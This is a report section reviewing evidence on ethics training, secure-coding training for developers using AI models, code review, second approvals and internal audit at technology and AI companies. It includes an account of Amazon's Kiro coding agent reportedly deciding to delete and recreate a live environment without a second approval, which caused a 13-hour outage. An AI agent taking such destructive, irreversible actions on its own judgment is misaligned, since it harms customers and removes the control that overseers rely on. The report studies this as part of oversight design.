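Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020) carried out the most rigorous test of ethics training with working teams, reported in *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*. The trial included 184 members of 34 science and engineering laboratories at the University of California, Riverside, and Scripps Research. The researchers assigned whole laboratories to the training or to a control group because colleagues who talk to each other can't be trained separately.

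Two trainers visited each laboratory in the training group for a 90-minute session on managing data, and returned two weeks later for an hour on who should be named as an author on a paper. They asked members to discuss how these issues arose in one of the laboratory's current projects, rather than lecturing on right and wrong, and showed them software for recording data and each person's contribution. A volunteer from the laboratory, usually a graduate student, helped lead the discussion so that the professor wouldn't dominate it. The control laboratories only completed the surveys.

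About four and a half months later, the researchers compared the groups' survey answers, allowing for what people had said before the training. They report three results as log odds, which convert into a multiplier on the odds:

- Members of trained laboratories were more likely to say that discussion in the laboratory had changed their views on research ethics (log odds 0.76, or about 2.1 times the odds).
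- They were much more likely to say that their laboratory had an authorship policy (2.13, or about 8.4 times the odds).
- They were no more likely to say that it had a data management policy (0.03, or almost exactly the same odds).

As a hypothetical example, if 40% of members would otherwise have reported an authorship policy, multiplying the odds by 8.4 would raise that share to about 85%.

The researchers also grouped other questions into six scales, and the trained laboratories did better on all six. Their members considered ethics more relevant to their work, found discussions more respectful and reported fewer disagreements. They also said they better understood the reasons for authorship and data policies, and they placed more value on preserving research materials. The article gives the sizes of these six effects only in a chart.

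Every outcome was self-reported, and nobody inspected a laboratory's policies, data or papers. Plemmons and colleagues acknowledge that the trained laboratories may not have written any new authorship policies, because members might have learned only that an existing arrangement counted as one. Members understood the reasons for a data policy better but were no more likely to report having one, so training may have improved their understanding without changing the laboratory's practice.

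The sample is another limit. Only 30 of the 458 laboratories invited at Riverside completed the study, and each received a $1,000 travel grant for a graduate student. In the trained laboratories, 65% of participants answered the final survey, compared with 76% in the control group. If those who stopped replying were the people who disliked the training, the results overstate its benefits.

The random assignment still makes this stronger evidence than the Princeton study. Two and a half hours of training probably changed how members of willing laboratories saw their discussions, and the change lasted for months. An AI company has similar teams, with senior people who decide and junior people who may notice problems first. But a laboratory can settle authorship by itself, whereas a product team may need other teams' agreement to remove a hazard.

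### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Between 2019 and 2025, Google staff ran more than 70 facilitated workshops, called Moral Imagination, for about 1,000 people in product and research teams. The workshops aim to make engineers see the ethical side of their technology as part of their job. Lange and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, describe the method and the ways it goes wrong.

A workshop takes one or two days. Beforehand, a facilitator talks to whoever requested it, often the team's leader, to learn about the project and write a "technomoral scenario", a story about the team's technology in a future where its ethical effects have become obvious. The workshop then has three phases:

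1. In Reflect, participants play people with different interests in the technology, such as users, regulators or attackers, and describe how it looks to them.
2. In Articulate, the team discusses which values are at stake, who could be affected, what its responsibilities are and what it doesn't know.
3. In Action, the team writes "Responsibility Objectives", which are specific investigations, design changes or reviews that it commits to, and puts them in its normal planning documents.

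The paper's main idea is that engineers will engage with a workshop only if they have "epistemic trust" in it, meaning that they find it credible, relevant and useful. The paper divides this trust into five dimensions, lists 23 ways workshops lose it and proposes nine design principles in response. The table gives one example for each dimension.

| Dimension | What participants need to believe | How a workshop can fail | Matching principle |
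|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The content concerns their own work | The scenario doesn't fit the project | Contextual tailoring: build the scenario from the project's real features |
| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak | Senior engineers dominate and juniors defer | Structured voice distribution: collect written answers before anyone talks |
| Agency | The problem is theirs to think through | They pass responsibility to managers or lawyers | Deliberative ownership: return to what the team can influence |
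| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | A facilitator makes a technical mistake | Dual-expertise facilitation: use people fluent in both ethics and technology |
| Alignment | Ethics supports their work | The conclusions never reach the project | Artefact integration: put commitments in existing planning documents |

In one workshop, a senior manager used the ethical questions to justify decisions he had already made, and his junior colleagues stayed mostly silent. The facilitators began collecting written answers before discussion and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, those engineers were openly challenging his account. In another workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the team's system, and several engineers visibly lost interest. A colleague with more technical knowledge regained their interest by admitting the mistake and explaining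 why the ethical point still held. Lange and colleagues note that some other teams never recovered from such errors.

Facilitators who win trust by presenting ethics as a way to achieve the team's goals may also find it harder to question those goals, especially as they work for the same company as the team. The cases in the paper end with livelier discussion, newly identified risks, revised objectives, or a presentation and a website. None ends with a cancelled or visibly safer product, although the method invites teams to consider dropping a project.

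The paper did not formally measure outcomes, and it describes its failure modes and principles as hypotheses. Its evidence comes from facilitators' notes, interviews and observations of ten workshops, and it acknowledges that facilitators may have judged their own work too kindly. There was no systematic check of whether teams carried out their Responsibility Objectives. The paper reports that objectives written into planning documents kept coming up in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general conversation usually had little visible effect afterwards. But teams that wrote objectives into their plans were probably more committed from the start, which may partly explain the difference.

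All the teams volunteered, so the paper can't show how the workshops would go with teams that didn't want them. Even these teams sometimes postponed when they were close to a launch, although that may be when a workshop is most useful. The paper concludes that trust within a team is necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation. Trust is surely not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is still a guess, because a reviewer could also make a distrustful team build a safer product.

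### Which design choices the evidence favours

Discussing ethics with a whole team, using its current work, is the best-supported approach. The laboratory trial provides moderate evidence that this changes how people talk and what they understand, and Google's experience and the business ethics findings on focused workshops are consistent with that. None of this evidence shows that teams then build safer systems. The control laboratories received no new training, so the trial also didn't isolate the value of using the team's own work, and a good lecture might have worked equally well.

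Companies also have reason not to rely on a code alone, though one small experiment can't prove that codes are useless. They should still have one, since it costs little and gives staff something to cite when they object.

Format probably matters as well. An analysis of the same 66 studies that showed sizeable benefits found that lessons in how to reason through a problem worked best face to face. Online teaching worked best when it stuck to compliance rules, and courses that mixed the two formats did best overall. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because the courses also differed in their teachers and students, but it suggests that an online module is a poor choice for teaching judgement.

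Only weak evidence supports spacing out a few sessions, teaching through famous scandals, pairing an ethicist with an engineer, or collecting written answers before discussion. These practices cost so little that a company could adopt them anyway.

It is not known whether training should be compulsory. The laboratories, Google's teams and the students in Princeton's study all volunteered to take part. A company that required everyone to attend, perhaps to have a record for the EU's AI literacy duty, would be doing something these studies didn't test. There is some reason for caution, because the Google participants who saw ethics as an obstacle had often been through a disappointing mandatory course or ethics review.

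Only Google's informal observations support asking each team to finish the training with a specific commitment in its project plan, but these commitments would make the training much easier to evaluate, because the company could count how many of the promised design changes each team had made after three months.

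## Teaching safety and security skills and what it changes in the product

Skills training is easier to test than ethics training because its effect should appear in what developers build. Researchers can have developers build something after a secure-coding course and count the security faults in it, whereas after an ethics course they usually have to ask people how they think or what they would do. The fault count is still a proxy measure, since attackers may never find a given fault, but developers can't lower it just by telling researchers what they want to hear.

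Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2024) searched the literature and found no study whose main purpose was to measure whether training makes code safer (*Training Developers to Code Securely*). Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) have since run one with developers who use AI to write code (*A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*).

### Twelve developers before and after training

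Kharma and colleagues asked 12 developers to build the part of a web application that manages user accounts, including registration, login, password resets and stored documents. Each developer did this once before training and once after. Six had up to five years' professional experience and six had more. All 12 used the same version of GPT-5.2 and started from the same project, which contained no finished features.

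The developers worked from two sets of requirements of similar difficulty. Half began with one set and half with the other, so that any difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for an effect of training. The requirements described what the software should do but not how to make it secure.

The training package had three parts:

- Lessons covered common security problems.
- A model of software as six layers, from the programming language up to the application's own rules, helped developers work out where each protection belongs.
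- A template for prompts made developers state what a feature should do, which software versions it runs on, how it should handle logins, permissions, input and errors, and what it assumes about security.

For example, a developer might once have asked the AI for a page where users can download their documents. With the template, they would also require the server to check that a document belongs to the person requesting it.

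Two of the researchers independently reviewed all 24 submissions by hand. They graded each weakness they confirmed as critical, high, medium or low, and gave every submission a score:

score = 4 × critical + 3 × high + 2 × medium + low

Across all 12 developers, the totals were:

- before training: 4 × 24 + 3 × 80 + 2 × 38 + 20 = 432
- after training: 4 × 5 + 3 × 54 + 2 × 33 + 19 = 267

The weighted score therefore fell by 38%. Weaknesses fell by 31%, from 162 to 111, and critical ones fell from 24 to 5. Scores improved for nine developers, worsened for one and stayed the same for two. A paired test gave a p-value of 0.0059, so a pattern this lopsided would be rare if scores were as likely to rise as to fall.

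Improvement varied widely. The total number of weaknesses fell by 51, and two developers accounted for 25 of that drop, while one of the nine who improved did so by only one point. One of the two developers counted as unchanged went from 9 weaknesses to 14, but the score stayed at 28 because three critical weaknesses disappeared and most of the new ones were minor. Junior developers improved by a median of 20 points and senior developers by 5, but with six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

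Some kinds of fault barely changed:

| Kind of fault | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, passwords and account recovery | Accepting weak passwords | 47 | 26 |
| Permissions | Letting one user open another's files | 30 | 14 |
| Logging and error messages | Writing private data to a log | 28 | 20 |
| Sensitive data and cryptography | Storing secrets unencrypted | 16 | 15 |
| Resistance to overload and abuse | Allowing unlimited password guesses | 13 | 15 |
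| Debugging features | Leaving debugging code switched on | 12 | 8 |
| Sessions and browser requests | Failing to end old sessions | 8 | 8 |
| Input checks and links to other systems | Trusting unchecked input | 6 | 4 |
| File handling | Accepting dangerous uploads | 2 | 1 |

Kharma and colleagues suggest that training helped most where developers could write the protection into a prompt as an explicit requirement, while cryptography and defences against abuse depend more on the framework's default settings and on deeper expertise. This is plausible, but a developer could also write a limit on password guesses into a prompt, so the course may have given that defence too little attention.

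### How much of the improvement came from training

Everyone did the untrained run first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. By the second run, the developers had already built a similar system with the same model and project. Swapping the two sets of requirements doesn't remove this effect. A control group that built both sets without training in between would have measured it, but the study had none.

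The training also told developers that security mattered. *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026) describes laboratory experiments in which asking developers to code securely raised the odds that they stored passwords safely by up to 30 times. Kharma's requirements did not include such a request before the training, so a one-line reminder might have achieved part of the same result.

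The study's authors reviewed the submissions, and the paper doesn't mention any attempt to hide from them which ones came after training, so they may have unconsciously graded those more leniently. But lenient severity grades alone can't explain the result, because the number of weaknesses also fell significantly. The score also doesn't adjust for how much each developer built, and a developer who finished fewer features would have had fewer places to make mistakes.

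Because the package combined lessons, a model and a template, the study can't show which part helped. It also didn't test the developers again months later or put their software into use. In Kirkpatrick's terms, it measured learning under test conditions. The study is decent evidence that developers can get safer code from an unchanged AI model shortly after training, but poor evidence of how much of the gain a company would keep.

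### A paragraph instead of a course

A company may be able to get some of the benefit without training anyone. For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote 100 descriptions of web applications and gave each to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords, protecting cookies and letting users act only on their own data.

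Automated scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application when the prompt included the paragraph, after adjusting for differences such as complexity. The effect was similar for both agents. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

That resembles the 31% drop in Kharma's study, but the two studies probably captured different faults. Most of Andročec's reduction was in faults involving browser protections, cookie settings and overly detailed error messages. Kharma's biggest reductions were in permission and login faults, which scanners often miss because a missing permission check can look like ordinary code. A company might therefore benefit from using both.

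As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications relied on, and serious warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344. Warnings per package did not rise, but each extra package is one more to audit. The agents also sometimes added login features to applications that had no users.

Naming suitable packages in the prompt might prevent most of these warnings. Among the JavaScript applications built with the paragraph, 67 used at least one of three packages that bring in a long chain of other software, and they averaged 5.1 serious warnings each. Another 12 met the same requirements using only simpler packages and had none. This comparison was not randomised, and Andročec devised it after seeing the data.

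Someone has to know which packages to name and which requirements an application needs. A company could train a few people to a high standard and put their knowledge into instructions that every developer's agent receives. These instructions would reach new staff immediately but would not replace review. The paragraph seemed to help less with complex applications, and Andročec expects it to help mainly when an agent is building something new rather than changing existing code.

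### Evidence from other developers and a live product

Earlier studies of security training give mixed results, and later researchers have sometimes misread them. In a 2016 contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, teams wrote software and then attacked each other's. The organisers reported a large effect for an online security course, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.086). Later papers treated this as evidence that training makes little difference. Ryan and colleagues object that a study can fail to reach significance even when training works, especially if some people in the comparison group have taken other courses.

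In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small website, with or without Google's Gemini, and scored its security from 0 to 5. Among those whose websites worked, people with security experience averaged 1.95 and people without it averaged 2.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is only limited evidence against security training, because "security experience" included jobs and hobbies as well as courses, and the researchers had told everyone to pay attention to security. Developers with more years of programming experience wrote more secure code, so general skill may matter more than a short security course.

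The evidence closest to a deployed outcome comes from a master's thesis, *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020). It studied 78 projects on a technology company's live web application, for which the company paid outside hackers to report security flaws. Hackers found at least one flaw in 12 of the 50 projects (24%) whose leader had attended a cybersecurity exercise, and in 13 of the 28 (46%) whose leader had not.

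The company did not choose at random who attended, so the trained leaders may already have been more careful. Projects from before the training may also have been online for longer, giving hackers more time to find flaws. Leaders' scores in the exercise were not significantly linked to the number of flaws, which weakens the case that the skills they learned made the difference. Projects that completed a security checklist had a similar advantage, with flaws in 22% of them compared with 45% of the others. A checklist is cheaper than a course, but careful teams may also be more likely to complete one.

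### Vendors' claims

Companies that sell training report much larger gains. In *Trust Score Reveals the Value of Secure-by-Design Upskilling Initiatives*, Madou (2024) claims that customers of the training company Secure Code Warrior reduced vulnerabilities by 22% to 84%. The figures come from 26% of its customers, and the article does not explain how the company chose them. If customers with good results were more willing to share data, the range would overstate the typical reduction. The article also describes no comparison with similar companies that bought no training, so new scanning tools or safer frameworks could account for some of the reduction.

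Surveys of satisfied users are weaker evidence still. Security Magazine reports a survey of 129 software professionals in which continuous training "greatly improved code security" at over 60% of the organisations that adopted it. This appears to be based on respondents' opinions rather than a count of faults. Developers are poor judges of their own code's security. Kharma and colleagues cite a randomised study in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security.

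These claims could still be true. A vendor with data from hundreds of companies could test them properly by training some teams a few months before others and publishing the fault counts for both groups.

### Who receives security training

In the best available survey, Ryan and colleagues questioned 962 people in 59 countries who code frequently. Only 39.6% said they had been offered training in software security or privacy, and some of those described only general workplace advice, such as how to avoid phishing emails. Just 220 of the 962 respondents (23%) described training in secure coding.

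The quality of the training varied widely. One respondent's training consisted of reading a document and signing it. Six people spoke well of Secure Code Warrior's exercises, but another called them mostly a waste of time because they covered problems that the team never faced. At least five did not or could not attend the training they were offered. Only 36 respondents, under 4%, described training that was both relevant and at least monthly, though many answers were too brief to judge on both counts.

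The survey closed in January 2022, before AI-generated code was common, and recruited largely through online programming communities, so it can't show how much training AI companies provide today. It does suggest that a company whose security training is an annual video should not expect results like Kharma's, whose developers worked through material designed for their specific task.

### Developers who build on other companies' models

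In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined how downstream developers handle AI safety risks, including biased output and misuse as well as security. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86 and classified 874 incidents from a public database of harms involving AI.

The developers were already well aware of the risks. In the survey, 97% rated checking the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important, and 87% said the same about the model's reliability. Their practices were much less consistent. Some tested safety by asking a model a few random questions, while others combined automated measurements with human review. Only five of the 18 interviewees described studying information about a model's risks before using it. Among survey respondents, 13% never collected users' feedback about safety.

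Developers also seemed to underrate misuse. They rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important of the eight concerns in the survey, yet it featured in 31% of the incidents. Unreliable models featured in half of them. The incidents may not have involved these developers' products, and a database of publicly reported harms will miss many private failures, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what a course should cover.

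This suggests a course that only raises awareness would add little. Teaching could help with the knowledge gaps that 86% of respondents called a challenge, for instance by showing developers how to build a test set for their own product. It would help less with the staff shortage that 83% reported or with model makers' poor documentation. One interviewee said no metric exists for deciding whether a model is safe enough. A teacher can't supply one, but a company can set its own threshold for release.

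### Courses for AI safety work

Several programmes train people for AI safety work. ARENA, an intensive course in London, teaches programmers to build language models, examine their inner workings and test them for dangerous behaviour. MATS pairs participants with experienced researchers who supervise their research for several months. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss AI's risks and ways to reduce them. ARENA's exercises are the closest to the skills training described above, while MATS is more like an apprenticeship.

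Between them, these programmes publish how participants rated them, the research participants produced and the jobs they took afterwards. Jobs are a better measure than ratings, because an employer has judged the graduate's skills and the graduate has a chance to use them. If the field is short of skilled people, training more of them is a reasonable goal.

But a graduate getting a job does not show that the training changed a deployed product. Selective programmes admit people who might have found the same job anyway, and a graduate may take a place that an equally good applicant would have filled. Once hired, graduates may do research that no company uses, or find a hazard and lack the authority to stop a release.

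Programmes could test whether their course changed people's careers by comparing graduates with applicants who narrowly missed admission. To learn whether it changed any AI system, they would also have to ask employers whether a graduate's work had led them to fix, delay or cancel a release.

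## Reviewing and approving developers' work

A developer who completes a course can still miss a hazard, or find one but lack the authority to remove it. Supervision gives someone else a chance to catch the hazard. A change to an AI product may go through up to six checks, which the table lists in order. Companies can reserve some checks for risky or important changes.

| Check | Who decides | What they see | What they can block | How it becomes a formality |
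|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Whoever sets permissions for a system | The access someone asks for | Any action outside those permissions | Staff get broad access that nobody later removes |
| Peer review | Another engineer | The changed code and the author's explanation | Merging the change | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Second approval | A second authorised person | A proposed action, such as deleting a database | That action | Approvers say yes to everything |
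| Ethics or safety review | Specialist staff, who may only advise | The product's purpose, test results and documents | Sometimes a release, often nothing | Teams fill in forms after settling the design |
| Release sign-off | Senior managers or a committee | A summary of results and remaining risks | The release | The launch date is already fixed |
| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | Records, staff and systems across the company | Usually nothing directly | Auditors confirm only that documents exist |

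A strong board can't make up for careless peer review, because the board may understand the product but won't read the code. Peer reviewers read it, though they may know little about the people who will use the product.

The last column of the table describes a problem that is familiar in other industries. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters such as the Challenger space shuttle explosion to explain why organisations fail to act on known risks. One reason is that staff come to treat risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. Business pressure encourages this, because safety work seems to add cost and delay.

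### Limits on access

Permissions determine in advance which systems a developer, or an agent working for them, can read or change. Once set correctly, they don't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if its instructions were poor. But engineers have to stop and ask whenever they lack a permission, so companies are tempted to grant more access than a job requires.

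Tight limits on an agent's actions barely hinder it when it mainly needs to read. The Amazon team behind Kiro, a coding agent, uses an agent to investigate alarms about its own service. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9% of that agent's actions only read information, and that the team can restrict the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on call. An agent that installs software can't work under such tight limits, because it has to make changes. Even under tight limits, a convincing but wrong diagnosis could lead the engineer to make a bad decision.

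### Peer review and faults after release

The best-known study of whether peer review prevents faults is *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014), by McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues. They examined three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and compared the number of faults in each component after release with two measures of review. Coverage was the share of changes that someone had reviewed. Participation was how involved the reviewers were, and it was low where developers approved their own changes or nobody discussed a change before it was merged. The comparison allowed for other influences, such as the component's size, complexity and earlier faults.

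They estimated that low coverage added up to two faults to a component and low participation up to five. Some components had many faults even though reviewers had approved most of the changes. These results suggest that reviewers' involvement matters at least as much as coverage. A company can raise coverage by making review compulsory, but it can't force reviewers to read carefully.

A later replication weakens this evidence considerably. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google Chrome. The estimated effect of review varied greatly depending on which other factors were included, and models that ignored review fitted the data as well or better. Earlier faults, size and authorship were the strongest predictors. Changes without discussion also tended to be in files that already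 had many faults, so poor review may be partly a sign of existing problems in the code rather than their cause.

Review may still be useful. Its effect is hard to measure in a project that reviews nearly everything, because there are few unreviewed changes to compare. The size of the benefit is uncertain, so a company shouldn't assume that compulsory approval will noticeably reduce the faults that reach users.

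Reviewers also seem to miss many security faults unless asked to look for them. In *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (2016), di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli studied Chromium, Chrome's open-source project, and found that about 1% of reviewers' comments addressed security issues. Most changes may have raised no such issue, so this figure alone doesn't prove neglect. In an experiment for *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues had 150 participants review code that contained vulnerabilities. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change.

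A company could add that request to its review tool at almost no cost. The request might work less well once engineers have seen it many times, so it probably makes sense to show it only for changes to sensitive parts of a product, such as logins.

Data on industry practice can't show how much review helps. In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues analysed 322 assessments of security practices at 211 companies, but the assessments recorded which activities each company had adopted, not how many faults followed. They cite research on 2,386 healthcare organisations that linked investing in security before an incident to fewer failures than investing afterwards, but those investments covered much more than code review.

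### Reviewing AI-written code

AI agents give reviewers more code to read, and bad AI-written code can look good. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells a code review tool, told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that seemed valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, but Loker said it would have taken down the company's database. This is one anecdote from a vendor, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are.

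Larger volumes of work seem to slow review down. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their reviews took 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs per developer. This comparison doesn't show that tired reviewers let the extra bugs through, and if the teams were of similar size, those that used AI heavily had fewer bugs per change.

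Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms separates the effect of AI tools from general trends more convincingly, and also found that reviews slowed after firms adopted agents. Slower review isn't necessarily worse, since reviewers in that study also left more comments and sent more changes back, so they were evidently still reading at least some of the code.

The greater danger is that managers will press reviewers to keep up with the agents' output. In *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), Cohen, whose company sold review software, analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer faults per line than average in 87% of cases. The fast reviewers may have had cleaner code. But if reading faster does make reviewers miss faults, someone who reviews for four hours a day can properly read only about 1,800 lines.

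None of these studies measured how many more faults reviewers miss as their workload grows. A larger workload clearly takes up more of reviewers' time, but the evidence that it makes them less effective is only indirect. Companies can protect reviewers' time by sorting changes by risk, as Anthropic's Claude Code team does, but this works only if the sorting software correctly identifies the dangerous changes.

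### Second approval and Amazon's Kiro outage

A company can require a second person to approve actions that are too dangerous to leave to one, such as deleting a live database or switching off a model's safety filter for every user. Approvers who receive dozens of routine requests a day may start saying yes out of habit. The rule also gives no protection if an engineer or agent can get around it.

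A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how a second approval can be missing when it is needed. The outage affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of the cause.

Citing four people familiar with the matter, the newspaper article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reports that engineers had let Kiro make changes and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required. One senior employee described this outage and another as small but "entirely foreseeable".

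Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It described the event as extremely limited and said no customers had inquired about it. It also denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

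These accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and in both accounts someone had too much access. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in calling the outage a user error. Narrower permissions or a second approval for deletions could have prevented the outage whether the error was the user's or Kiro's.

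Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. It told the Financial Times that it had also introduced staff training, which isn't in its public statement. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. It's also unclear when the review takes place. A colleague who approves an engineer's access may never see the commands that the engineer's agent later runs. Reviewing every deletion would protect customers better but take longer.

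Amazon's statement includes no figures on incidents before and after the changes. Even if outages became rarer, it would be hard to tell whether the peer review or the training had helped, because the company introduced both in response to the same incident.

A similar dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that an internal document initially listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes.

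Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second reviewer who relied on the same wiki might have approved the same mistake.

NDTV reported that Amazon had also begun a 90-day "code safety reset", under which engineers needed two reviews before deploying changes to 335 critical systems. This rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it covered all changes, whether or not they were made with AI. Two reviews take more staff time, and Roytburg notes that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October.

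### Ethics and safety review

Ethics and safety reviewers consider what a product is for and whom it could harm, which an engineer reading a code change may never do. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the US who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most had little formal power over products, so they had to gain influence in other ways.

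Many began by building personal relationships, because no rule required product teams to tell them what the teams were making. They looked for problems in widely used products, where people would notice a fix, or for small problems they could fix quickly. Some agreed on shared performance targets with product teams. At some companies, ethics reviews were optional at first and became compulsory once senior leaders supported them.

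Other ethics staff added their tests to tools that engineers already used. One company built a fairness measure into the platform where engineers compare versions of a product, so the engineers saw it alongside the business results.

Ethics staff also learned that the most effective argument for a change was that the law required it. One interviewee said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Another argument that worked was that a fix would improve the product for its users. During a scandal or an election, companies gave staff more freedom to act, and an emergency fix sometimes grew into a permanent project.

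These methods made it easier to measure problems than to get them fixed. One scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined the work on a major product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Another interviewee said there was "virtually no way" to get a fairness problem fixed if it posed no legal risk and fixing it would significantly harm the product's results.

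Ethics staff sometimes changed a product. One ethics team wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered this capability a selling point, but it accepted more cautious advice about other parts of the system. In another case, a company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems. Ahlawat and colleagues say such quick fixes reduce visible harm without addressing its cause. Interviewees also said companies had known before release about some of the problems that later dominated the news.

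The study is good evidence of how ethics staff can lose an argument, but not of how often they do. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed no one outside ethics work about these disputes, and many interviewees admitted they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. The interviews took place from February to July 2023, and companies may have given ethics teams more or less power since then.

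Several interviewees didn't want the final say. One argued that product managers should decide because they also have to consider a model's cost and its benefits to users. That is a fair argument against giving ethics staff a veto over everything, but it's much weaker when a model could cause severe harm, because the product manager gets credit for the launch while other people bear most of the harm.

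### Release sign-off

At sign-off, someone who can stop the release should see the findings of earlier reviews. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies with established processes had several checkpoints and required teams to document a product's risks, fairness and performance. Some senior leaders read these documents closely and asked whether teams had picked favourable data. Reviewers insisted on essential changes before release and scheduled others for later versions. A team preparing a new launch can easily postpone those later changes again.

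The people who approve a release often depend on evidence from people who want it to go ahead. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 aircraft was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. But the MAX-8's version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it took a model's good record as a chatbot to prove that the model could safely control a user's email account. Setting a stop rule before testing begins would leave less room for such arguments.

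### Internal audit

Internal auditors examine whether a company's other checks work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that frontier laboratories adopt this practice, which is already standard in banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would report directly to the board. They would work separately from the product and safety teams, and their incentives would not depend on releasing models. This is one way to give a board the assurance that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

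The auditors could examine three levels of a company's safety work:

- At the model level, they would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's real behaviour and whether its filters withstand attack.
- At the system level, they would check whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use.
- At the governance level, they would check whether the right people make decisions, with the right information and enough independence.

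Governance audits are the cheapest and least disruptive, but they can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they require scarce specialists and quickly go out of date. A company that wants to say it has internal audit while spending as little as possible will therefore be tempted to choose governance audits, which reveal the least about its product.

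Gomez and colleagues favour an internal audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Outsiders may doubt that a fully internal team can judge its own company impartially, and an engineer who moves into audit could have to check controls they helped design. A fully external team looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works and would need access to more of its secrets. It may also want to sell the company other services.

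Besides a company's policies, auditors need interviews and incident records to check whether staff follow the rules, and system logs to check whether technical controls work. Giving auditors access can create a security risk, because anyone who stole a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could misuse it without the developer's safeguards. Companies can limit this risk by controlling how auditors see sensitive material. For example, OpenAI gave the safety organisation Apollo Research time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models. If a company withholds evidence that auditors need, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

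Timing is another obstacle. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between audits. A faster, narrower review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the time between releases. More frequent audits would also take time from the safety and engineering staff who answer auditors' questions. Automated checks could reduce that burden, but they would also need to be audited.

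The proposal draws on other industries and a few outside reviews of AI companies, and it includes no trial of internal audit at a frontier laboratory. Auditors usually can't hold a release themselves, so their findings change a product only if the board or management acts on them. A board could make audits more useful by having auditors take a sample of released changes and find out what the reviewers of each one saw, whether anyone objected and who overruled any objections.

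## Deciding when to stop work after a warning

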